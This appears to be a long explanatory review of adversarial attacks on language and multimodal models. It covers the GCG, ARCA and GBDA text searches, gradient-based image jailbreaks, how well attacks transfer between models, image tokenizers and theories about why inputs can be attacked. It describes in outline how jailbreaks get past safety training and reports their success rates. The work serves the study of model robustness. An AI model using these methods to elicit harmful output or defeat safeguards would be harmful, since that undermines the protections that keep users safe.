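With 20 free tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible strings is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{93},$$

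or about $10^{94}$. Nobody can try them all. Even an attacker who changes only one token at a time has about a million swaps to choose from at every step.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG. At each step in the standard settings, the program shortlists 256 replacements for each of the 20 positions, picks 512 of these 5,120 swaps at random, runs the model on each and keeps the best. After 500 steps, it has made 256,000 model queries and tried fewer than one in $10^{88}$ of the possible strings.

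Each step of an image attack takes one forward pass through the model and one backward pass to compute the gradient, with no candidates to test. Attacks on classifiers often need only tens of steps.

Text is harder to search than images because one gradient gives an image attacker a useful direction for every pixel at once, whereas GCG makes 512 queries before changing a single token. The number of possible strings does not by itself explain the difficulty, since there are vastly more possible images and attacks on images still succeed.

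### The brute-force test

Shortly before GCG appeared, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) asked whether the failure of text attacks meant that language models were robust. It used two of the best attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA improves a prompt one token position at a time. GBDA uses gradients to adjust probabilities over tokens, then samples tokens from them.

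The test began with harmless conversations between a person and an assistant. Each attack could add at most 30 tokens to the user's message, before or after the question, and it succeeded if the model's answer contained a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The chat format put a fixed marker between the user's text and the answer. This made the task harder than in earlier tests, where attackers controlled the tokens immediately before the answer.

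| Model | Training | ARCA, before question | ARCA, after question | GBDA, before question | GBDA, after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No chat or safety training | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | Chat training only | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | Trained to avoid toxic output | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Vicuna looked robust, even though the scoring favored the attacks. A program checked only whether the toxic phrase appeared, so it counted as a successful attack one answer in which Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was kidding.

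These rates could mean that Vicuna had few adversarial inputs or that the attacks were too weak to find them. To tell these possibilities apart, Carlini and colleagues needed cases where they knew an adversarial input existed, so they built some by brute force on GPT-2.

In one test of attacks on GPT-2, researchers started with text that the model almost always continues in the same way, such as "Barack", which it follows with "Obama". They put every possible sequence of a given number of tokens in front of the text, or a million random sequences when there were too many to try, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. A few sequences changed the continuation. For example, if the added tokens opened a bracket just before the name, GPT-2 might close the bracket instead of adding the surname. The researchers then made the least likely continuation the goal of the attack. Brute force had already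 found a sequence that produced this continuation, so they knew a solution existed even when an attack failed to find one.

The attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens and had to elicit a continuation that about one sequence in a million produced. ARCA succeeded in 11.1% of cases and GBDA in 3.1%. ARCA's success rate rose to 14.6% with twice as many tokens, 25.8% with five times as many and 30.6% with ten times as many. GBDA's reached only 9.5% with ten times as many, so both attacks still failed in most cases.

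This is strong evidence that the two attacks were poor, but only indirect evidence about Vicuna. Brute force required too much compute to run on the larger models, and the attacks aimed to produce harmless tokens, not toxic phrases. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that attacks that fail on GPT-2, an easier target, are unlikely to do better on aligned models.

The test also shows that working strings can be rare in a space this large and still be numerous. If one 20-token string in a million works, about $10^{88}$ of the $10^{94}$ strings work. A million random guesses would then have a 63% chance of including one that works, which is far better than ARCA did.

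### What a better search found

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed against aligned models, and within months GCG did. In the harder of two tests, Zou and colleagues searched for prompts that would make a model output an exact harmful string, 16 tokens long on average. GCG found such prompts for 88% of the strings on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while GBDA found none for either model.

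AutoPrompt, the closest earlier method, chooses one position at each step and tries all its candidates there, while GCG spreads its candidates over every position. With the same number of candidates per step and the same models, AutoPrompt succeeded for only 25% of the strings on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2. GCG's small change to the search more than tripled the success rate on Vicuna, to 88%, so AutoPrompt's lower rate there mostly reflected its weaker search rather than the model's robustness. The 88% is not directly comparable with ARCA's 8%, because GCG could use the whole prompt and didn't have to work around an existing conversation.

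Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used GCG to find out how common such inputs are. They took 200 sentences each from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and the harmful strings of the GCG paper, and searched for 20-token gibberish prompts that would make a model output each one. They succeeded for 66% of the Wikipedia sentences and 81% of the harmful ones on Vicuna-7B, and for 40% and 55% on LLaMA2-7B. Harmful text was at least as easy to obtain as harmless text, which suggests that safety training gave these models little protection against gibberish.

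The comparison isn't perfect, because the kinds of text differ in other ways. Shorter targets were much easier to produce, with GCG succeeding on Vicuna-7B for 91% of targets of up to 10 tokens but fewer than 20% of those longer than 22. Allowing 30 tokens in the prompt instead of 20 raised the success rate on LLaMA2 for the Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%, so at least some of the earlier failures were due to the short prompt.

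The successful prompts were also fragile. When Cherepanova and Zou removed a single token, fewer than 20% still worked, and when they removed the punctuation, fewer than 3% did. Working strings therefore seem to be common but isolated. Searches may miss so many of them because a string one token away from working can score little better than one that is much further away.

Most of the evidence therefore favors hiding over removal, but it doesn't settle the question for the long targets that GCG missed, because nobody has run a brute-force search on those. GCG is also no longer the strongest text attack, so its failures on these models are even weaker evidence now than in 2024.

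### The same language model attacked through images

Multimodal models let researchers compare text and image attacks on the same language model. In the most common open design, a vision encoder processes the image, and a small network called an adapter converts the result into vectors for the language model. These vectors need not match the embedding of any real token. Gradients can be computed through every step from the pixels to the output, so an attacker can use ordinary projected gradient descent.

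Carlini and colleagues attacked four models of this kind: two versions of Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. They started from random images, set no meaningful limit on how much the pixels could change and allowed at most 500 steps. All four models produced the chosen toxic text every time, and the final images were still close to the starting ones. Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA are built on Vicuna, the same language model that ARCA had failed against in more than nine out of ten attempts.

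The image results prove that some vectors make the language model inside a multimodal model produce toxic text. Like the soft-token results from Zaremba and colleagues, they did not show that real text could have the same effect. That remained a conjecture until someone found strings that did.

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) compares image and text attacks more directly. Both attacks were run on Chameleon, a Meta model trained on images and text together, with the same objective and the same 80 harmful requests. Chameleon complied with 2.5% of the requests without an attack, 71.3% with optimized images and 63.8% with text optimized by GCG, so the two attacks differed by only six requests.

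The two channels differed more clearly in how much computation the attacks required. Both attacks needed around 100 steps per success, but Rando and colleagues estimate that the image attack used less than half as much computation as the text attack, even though it adjusted the equivalent of 1,024 tokens instead of 20. The estimate counts only the tokens that the attacker added. GCG must also reprocess the rest of the prompt for every candidate, so the real gap was probably wider.

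Attacks on images do not always have such large effects. In tests at Florida International University, barely visible pixel changes nearly doubled the number of harmful responses from BLIP-2 (Zimmerman, 2026, *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*). BLIP-2 was an old model by 2026, so the tests are weak evidence about current ones.

### Whether an attack on one model works on another

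An attacker who can't get a model's weights may still be able to attack it with an input prepared on an open model, which is called transfer. Adversarial images often transfer between classifiers, and GCG strings transfer between language models, though unevenly. Zou and colleagues made strings on small open models and tried several for each request. At least one worked for 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2.

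*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 open models and found that image jailbreaks almost never transferred between them. An image optimized on a model always jailbroke that model in fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not its language model had received safety training. Optimizing one image against eight models at once took no longer and worked on all eight, but the image failed on every model outside the group, including those that shared a vision encoder or language model with one in the group.

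Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between near-copies. In one test, the models started from identical parts, and some then trained on additional data. An image made on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. Another image lost most of its effect on the same model after two more passes through the training data. An image made by attacking eight near-copies together worked almost fully on a ninth, except when the ninth model's adapter had been trained in a separate first stage.

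One explanation they offer is that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A color image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 adjustable values, so the optimizer can exploit accidental details of one model, or even of eight. A string of 20 tokens leaves far less room for this. On this account, the continuous pixel values that make images easy to optimize also make the resulting attack less likely to work on other models.

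*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that attacks transfer when they change the input data that models share, and fail to transfer when they change a model's private representations. In the simplest case, one model computes $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ turns the input into a representation and $w$ reads the output from it. A second model uses rotated representations, $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and corrects for the rotation with the readout $Q^{\top}w$. The two models give identical outputs for every input, so any change to $x$ changes both outputs equally. But adding the same $\delta$ to each model's representation changes the first output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot Q\delta$.

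If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best such attack on the first model is as likely to help the second model as to harm it. Its effect on the second model is typically about $1/\sqrt{H}$ of its effect on the first. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or less than 2%.

Experimental results in several settings are consistent with this. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Pixel perturbations transferred between them, but perturbations of the inner layers mostly did not. Freely optimized embeddings placed at the start of a prompt also failed to transfer between language models. Gupta's team argues that an image acts like such an embedding in adapter-based models, because the language model learned from text and receives the image as unfamiliar vectors. They then ran GCG against pairs from a family of multimodal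 models that Schaeffer's team had also used, and tested the resulting text on 14 others. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, so text sometimes transferred completely where images had not.

Chameleon is harder to explain this way, because it has no adapter and learned from images and text together. Rando and colleagues still found no useful transfer. Images made on the 7-billion-parameter version never worked on the 30-billion-parameter version, and they raised the success rate on LLaVA by only 1.2 percentage points, while GCG raised it by 32.5. But GCG's success rate on the larger Chameleon was only 6.3%, so that model may have been hard to attack by any method.

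Later work suggests that better optimization can overcome much of the problem. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that images optimized on a single model transfer well to other models. The method restricts the image to patterns that survive changes of position, angle and size, and it rewards answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. It works by constraining the optimizer, which supports the first of Schaeffer's explanations. The results also mean that the failures of 2024 came at least partly from the attacks, as the failures on text had a year earlier.

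### Images turned into discrete tokens

Some multimodal models convert pictures into tokens before the language model processes them. An encoder network turns the picture into a sequence of vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$. The tokenizer then replaces each vector with the nearest entry $e_k$ in a fixed list, called a codebook:

$$q_i = \arg\min_k \|h_i - e_k\|_2.$$

The language model receives only the chosen entries. If discreteness itself offered protection, these models should be harder to attack through images than models with adapters.

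This rounding step removes changes that are too small to move a vector to another entry. It also blocks the gradient, because the output stays constant until it jumps. Chameleon has a tokenizer of this kind, so Rando and colleagues replaced the rounding with a small differentiable network to let the gradient through. The 71.3% success rate reported above is for Chameleon with this substitute. When they restored the real tokenizer, the rate fell to 47.5%, below GCG's. With a second type of substitute, restoring the tokenizer lowered the rate from 70.0% to zero.

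The attacker had optimized those images for a model slightly different from the real one, so this result is weak evidence of protection. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) removed most of this mismatch in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*. Their attack kept the real rounding when computing the model's output and skipped it only when computing the gradient.

The tokenized models had almost no robustness to this. FuseLIP, which matches pictures with text, correctly labeled 93.6% of unaltered pictures from Imagenette, an easy ten-category subset of ImageNet. Its accuracy fell to 2.6% at a bound of 2/255 and to zero at 4/255. The accuracy of a classifier based on another tokenizer, UniTok, fell from 67.3% on the full ImageNet to zero at 2/255. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested a language model that answered questions about pictures using UniTok's tokens. Its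 average accuracy fell from 66.9% to 10.0% at 2/255 and to 6.4% at 4/255. They also made this model write captions they chose, including an insult and a request to transfer money, but they give only examples of these and no success rate.

Discreteness did not help because the rounding happens after the encoder has processed the pixels, which the attacker still controls. The encoder is an ordinary deep network, so it can turn a tiny change in the picture into a large change in $h_i$. Once a vector crosses the boundary between two codebook entries, the tokenizer selects a different token. A text search takes more computation because, with a text-only chatbot, the attacker has nothing continuous to adjust before the tokens.

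But changing the tokens was not enough for an attack to succeed. Even failed attacks on FuseLIP changed an average of 125 or 126 of a picture's 128 tokens. Many of the new codebook entries were presumably close enough to the old ones for the rest of the model to process them similarly. In that respect, image tokens may be more like pixel values than like words.

Adversarial training helped tokenized models much as it helps ordinary image classifiers. Bhagwatkar and colleagues retrained only the encoder, for one pass through ImageNet and without labels, so that altered pictures would produce nearly the same vectors as the originals. In their best setting, UniTok's robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 rose from zero to 25.6%, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67.3% to 50.4%. The new robust accuracy is still less than half that of the best ImageNet classifier on RobustBench's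 list, whose developers adversarially trained the whole network for that one task.

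## The sizes of the input and output spaces

Image tokenizers gave little protection because the attacker still controlled every pixel. According to the dimension hypothesis, classifiers are vulnerable mainly because the attacker can adjust thousands of numbers while the output has only a few possible values. A CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, takes in 3,072 numbers and chooses one of ten labels. By contrast, someone typing a short prompt controls only a few tokens, and a language model can write an enormous number of different answers. If the hypothesis is right, text generators have an advantage that better methods of searching for attacks could not remove.

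### How small changes add up

The linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used shows why the size of the input might matter. On a CIFAR-10 picture, an attacker who moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 in the worst direction changes the model's total by

$$\epsilon m n = \tfrac{8}{255} \times 3072 \times m \approx 96m.$$

where $m$ is again the average size of a weight. With random directions, the typical change is only about $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or $1.7m$, provided the weights are similar in size. Choosing the directions makes the same small changes about 55 times as effective.

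The attacker gains less from larger images than this sum suggests. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that $m$ isn't constant. Developers usually start training with weights that shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, to keep the scores from growing with the image, so the worst-case change grows as $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, which makes the change 7 times as large. They proved this for common architectures before training. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training, but it weakened and eventually disappeared as they penalized large gradients more strongly. They therefore attribute this growth to the classifiers rather than the images, since a sharper picture ought to be easier to recognize.

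Real networks aren't linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them more nonlinear in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack than in random directions. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that a linear approximation predicted the damage from small perturbations well. The sum is probably a fair estimate of the damage, but it can't fully explain it. It also leaves out the number of possible outputs.

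### A language model as a classifier

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) used language models to vary the sizes of both the input and the output. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens has $V^t$ possible continuations of $t$ tokens, and Fort treats each one as a class. Each class occupies a region of the input space. If the space has many more dimensions than there are classes, a typical point can be close to regions of every class, but if the classes far outnumber the dimensions, it can't be close to most of them.

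To avoid the difficulty of searching over tokens, Fort changed the embeddings of the first $a$ tokens directly, by up to 300 steps of gradient-based optimization. Both the original text and the target were random tokens. An attack succeeded only if the model, always picking its most probable token, produced the whole target exactly. Fort then found the target length $t_{\max}$ at which half of the attacks succeeded, and it grew in proportion to the number of tokens attacked:

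$$t_{\max} = \kappa a.$$

The constant $\kappa$, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate by controlling one input embedding.

Fort also shrank the input space by letting the attacker adjust only a fraction $f$ of each embedding's dimensions, and enlarged the output space by requiring one perturbation to work on $n$ texts at once, each with its own target. The law then becomes $t_{\max} = \kappa f a/n$, and the results for twelve combinations of these changes on Pythia-1.4B lay close to this line.

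To predict $\kappa$, Fort counts bits. An embedding of $d$ numbers, each stored with $p$ bits, gives the attacker $dp$ bits, and specifying one output token takes $\log_2 V$ bits. If the attacker needs $\chi$ input bits to fix one output bit, then

$$\kappa = \frac{dp}{\chi \log_2 V}.$$

For Pythia-70M, $d = 512$, $p = 16$, $V = 50{,}304$ and $\chi = 21.7$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{512 \times 16}{21.7 \times 15.62} \approx 24.2.$$

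This matches the measured value automatically, because Fort calculated $\chi$ from that value. The theory can fail only if $\chi$ differs between models. The fourth column below shows the $\kappa$ predicted for the other models using Pythia-70M's $\chi$.

| Model | Embedding size $d$ | Measured $\kappa$ | $\kappa$ predicted from Pythia-70M | $\chi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | – | 21.7 |
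| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 36.3 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 48.3 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 96.7 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 120.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 96.7 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 96.7 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 36.3 | 28.9 |

For the Pythia models, the predictions differ from the measured values by at most about a third, which is good for such a simple theory. But the largest Pythia model has a lower $\kappa$ than the next largest, despite its wider embeddings. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same embedding size as Pythia-1.4B and nearly the same vocabulary, yet Phi-1's multiplier is a third of Pythia-1.4B's and Phi-1.5's is three fifths. Fort's abstract gives a range for $\chi$ of about 16 to 25, and the values for all three non-Pythia models are above it. Embedding size matters, but something else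 about a model can change the result threefold.

An attack can also work when the altered embedding is far from the target. On Pythia-70M, putting up to 100 random tokens between them made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, one altered embedding still controlled about 8 output tokens.

### The comparison with real tokens

Fort repeated the experiment on Pythia-70M with ordinary tokens. At each of the first $a$ positions of a 40-token text in turn, the program tried the whole vocabulary and kept the token that made the target most likely. Forcing one chosen output token half the time took 11.7 input tokens, forcing two took 16.7, and forcing four took 33.4. On average, the attacker needed about 8 input tokens per output token, so $\kappa$ was about 0.12.

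The theory predicts how far $\kappa$ should fall when the attacker has only $\log_2 V$ bits per token instead of $dp$:

$$\frac{\kappa_{\text{token}}}{\kappa} = \frac{\log_2 V}{dp} = \frac{15.62}{8192} \approx 0.002.$$

The measured ratio was about 0.005, or 2.6 times the prediction. Fort considers this a close match for two such different attacks, which seems fair given that the multipliers differ by a factor of 200. Tokens gave the attacker more control per bit than embeddings did, probably because the model was trained on real tokens. On this evidence, typed text is harder to attack because it gives the attacker fewer bits, not because the model is more robust to it.

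But the figure of 8 tokens depends heavily on the search and the target. Fort's program made a single pass and never revised an earlier choice. When Cherepanova and Zou used GCG on Vicuna-7B, their 20-token prompts usually succeeded on targets of up to 10 tokens and usually failed on targets longer than 22, which suggests only one or two input tokens per output token. Their model was larger than Fort's, and their targets were sentences, which are more predictable than random tokens.

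### Why exact control is a poor measure of robustness

The number of possible inputs limits how well an attacker can force a model to output a random string. An attacker who controls $a$ tokens can submit at most $V^a$ different inputs, and each one leads to a single output if the model always picks its most probable token. The attacker can therefore reach at most $V^a$ of the $V^t$ possible $t$-token continuations, so no search can force most random targets longer than $a$ tokens. When the attacker controls embeddings instead, the same argument gives Pythia-70M a limit of 524 output tokens per embedding. Every model has such a limit, however robust it is, and Fort's $\chi$ measures how far below it the attack stayed.

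A high multiplier isn't necessarily a fault, either. When a capable chatbot repeats a random string of 100 tokens at a user's request, it is working properly, even though the user has dictated its output with little more than one input token per output token.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same measurement as Fort's, but as a study of text compression. Kuratov and colleagues optimized one input vector until a model with fixed weights could reproduce a chosen text from it with more than 99% of the tokens correct. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens from a book, or 792 tokens of random words. Capacity grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, as in Fort's law, and 16 vectors were enough for Llama-3.2-1B to reproduce 7,168 tokens. The limit depended on how unpredictable the text was to the model,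 not on its length. Pythia-2.8B had a lower capacity than Pythia-1.4B, so the dip in Fort's results was probably not an accident.

Their results are harder to reconcile with a constant $\chi$. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both have embeddings of 2,048 numbers, but one vector held 139 tokens of random words for Pythia and 316 for Llama. Fort's formula would give a $\chi$ of about 15 for Pythia and 6 for Llama. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better training lets a model use more of the vector's capacity. If so, a low $\chi$ partly reflects how capable the model is, and calling $\chi$ "attack resistance" is misleading.

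Unbounded control of the embeddings also doesn't require a larger input than output. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, study transformers, the usual architecture for language models, in the common form where each block computes $g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x$. The function $\mathrm{LN}$ rescales its input to a limited size, so the size of $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ can't exceed some number $M$. To obtain a chosen output $y$, one needs an $x$ for which

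$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

The right-hand side maps every point in a large enough ball to a point in the same ball. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function that does this maps at least one point to itself, and that point is the required $x$. Repeating the argument for each block shows that some sequence of input vectors produces any chosen sequence of output vectors of the same length, however the model was trained. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this by getting GPT-2 to output a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article written years after the model. The proof doesn't cover typed prompts or text generated one token at a time, and it doesn't show how hard the vectors are to find.

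Fort's experiments also did not limit the size of the perturbations. Attacks on image classifiers are surprising because they can alter a photograph invisibly, but Fort's attacks were more like replacing it. Fort lists size-limited attacks as future work.

### From exact strings to jailbreaks

The number of possible answers protects a chatbot much less than it seems to, because a jailbreak succeeds if it produces any one of a vast set of harmful answers. Specifying a particular 100-token string takes about 1,560 bits. If one continuation in a million were harmful enough to count, the attacker would need only 20 bits, which 11 input tokens would supply at Fort's rate for tokens.

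That calculation leaves out safety training, because it treats every continuation as equally easy to obtain. Training a model to refuse makes some answers much less likely than others while leaving $d$, $p$ and $V$ unchanged. The models Fort tested had at most 2.8 billion parameters and no safety training. Fort expects adversarial training to change $\chi$, but didn't measure the effect.

Jailbreak prompts can also be long. A thousand tokens contain about 15,600 bits, while a bound of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows at most 17 settings for each value, or about 12,600 bits in all. Input size therefore seriously limits the attacker only when they can add just a few tokens, as in the spam-filter tests by Howe and colleagues. Fort points out that systems that insert images or retrieved documents as vectors give the attacker even more bits.

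### Whether high dimension makes attacks unavoidable

Some theorems support a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which no classifier could be robust in a high-dimensional space. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat images as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. They use the fact that most of a large region's volume in such a cube lies close to its boundary. Suppose the classifier assigns a class no more than half of the cube, and let $U$ be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of an adversarial example, with probability at least

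$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. If the class were spread evenly over the cube, $U$ would be 1, and fewer than one image in 100,000 would be safe at that distance.

In real photographs, however, neighboring pixels tend to match, so photographs of cats fill a tiny part of the cube and $U$ is enormous. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) estimated that the volume image classes occupy shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. With values of $U$ that large, the guaranteed probability falls below zero, so the theorem doesn't rule out a robust classifier. As *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) notes, people seem to classify the same images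 robustly, which is also evidence that adversarial examples aren't inevitable.

Shafahi and colleagues themselves doubt that dimension is the main cause. They enlarged handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Ordinary classifiers became easier to fool, but the best achievable robustness can't change, because the larger picture contains no new information. They then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Both tasks have ten classes, yet the CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The sizes of the input and output spaces alone can't explain this difference, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class.

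Larger inputs made attacks easier on real photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same images to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels on a side, and attacked 192 networks. On pictures of vegetable seeds, one network that compressed its inputs as a defense withstood typical changes of about 1.4 steps out of 255 at the smallest size, but only 0.7 at the largest. Its tolerance halved, whereas the square-root rule predicts a sixfold drop for the 39-fold increase in input values. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong label, and the gap narrowed as the images grew. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

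Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli later studied the shape of the region that a network assigns to each class, rather than the size of the input, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). They collected images that a network assigned to a class with at least 90% confidence, and estimated how many directions the images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy rose as the number of directions fell, but the number was still about 250 for the most robust networks.

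All 18 networks had the same input size and the same ten labels, so neither can explain why some were more robust. It is less certain that high dimension causes fragility, because the high dimension could be partly a result of fragility. Salvatore and colleagues made their images by starting from random noise and changing it until the network was confident. A fragile network needs only a tiny change, so the images still vary in nearly as many directions as the noise did.

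They haven't tested language models, but they expect that exponentially many gibberish sequences lead to any given next token. The gibberish prompts that Cherepanova and Zou found are consistent with this. The corresponding measurement for jailbreaks would be the fraction of possible prompts that lead to harmful answers, before and after safety training.

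## Generative and discriminative training

Networks with the same input size and number of labels can differ greatly in robustness, so training must matter too. Language models might have an advantage because they learn to predict the text itself, while image classifiers learn only to choose a label. A model that has learned what its inputs normally look like might be harder to fool. Most of the evidence for this idea comes from generative classifiers, which are generative in a different sense from chatbots.

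### Two meanings of "generative"

A discriminative classifier directly learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the input given each label, and gets the label from Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}.$$

A generative classifier computes how probable a photograph's exact pixels would be in a picture of a cat, a picture of a dog and so on, then compares these probabilities.

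A language model is generative in the sense that it produces text. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns an answer of $T$ tokens the probability

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each factor is a classification over the vocabulary, the same kind of quantity a discriminative classifier computes. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) therefore describes the usual way of doing tasks with language models as discriminative.

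Pretraining blurs the distinction between generative and discriminative training. The model learns to predict every token of a document, including the kind of text that users later type as prompts, so it also learns $p(x)$, the probability of the prompt. But for a given prompt, $p(x)$ is the same for every possible answer, so it doesn't affect which answer the model gives.

A language model can also classify text by scoring the input given each label, rather than each label given the input. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2021) compares $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$ across labels, for example by measuring how probable a film review is after a statement that the film was great or terrible. This is practical with a few labels, but not for a chatbot, which would have to score the prompt against every answer it might give.

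### A two-class example

Li, Kumar and Pathak use artificial data to show why the direction might matter. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and 1,026 input values. The first value, the core feature, follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation 0.15, so it is enough to separate the classes. The second is a shortcut that points to the correct label 90% of the time, and the other 1,024 are noise.

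The discriminative model was logistic regression, and the generative one was linear discriminant analysis, which fits a normal distribution to each class. Their overall accuracy was similar, but the generative model did much better on examples where the shortcut pointed to the wrong class. It gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had been trained on thousands of examples.

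A generative model has to estimate how closely each feature follows the label. A core value of 1 favors the positive class by $2/0.15^2 \approx 89$ units of log-probability, while the shortcut contributes only $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. Logistic regression only needs a boundary that separates the training examples, so it can use the shortcut for most of them and fit the exceptions using the noise.

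The advantage of generative over discriminative training depends on the data. When Li, Kumar and Pathak raised the core feature's standard deviation to 0.6, the generative model did worse than logistic regression both on ordinary examples and on those with a misleading shortcut.

A feature that follows the label closely may also be easy for an attacker to change. Suppose the input had one more value, with mean $0.01y$ and standard deviation 0.001. It would typically contribute $2 \times 0.01^2/0.001^2 = 200$ units, more than twice as much as the core feature. An attacker could reverse that contribution by moving the value by 0.02, which would change the total from about $+289$ to $-111$. Even a generative classifier that knew the true distributions exactly would then choose the wrong label.

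### Non-robust features

Real photographs seem to contain many features like this. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that image classifiers are vulnerable because they use patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if

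$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0,$$

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not.

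To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabeled the image with that class. To a person, the training set would look mislabeled, with clear pictures of dogs labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled ones. If the adversarial changes only exploited meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have learned nothing useful.

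The classifier reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the wrong classes were chosen at random. The same training on the original data gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on the visible object would consistently choose the wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random wrong labels and 64.4% in the harder version, compared with 96.6% for the original data.

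This is good evidence that non-robust features exist and that classifiers use them, but it doesn't show that they explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples from which a new classifier can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights.

On this account, the training objective may matter, because a discriminative classifier can rely entirely on a few fragile patterns while a generative one has to model the whole image. But the mathematical model that Ilyas and colleagues use to explain vulnerability is generative. It fits a normal distribution to each class and labels an input by comparing likelihoods, and it is vulnerable in directions where the data vary very little, as in the example above. Adversarial training helps by making the model overestimate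 the variance in those directions, which generative training alone doesn't do.

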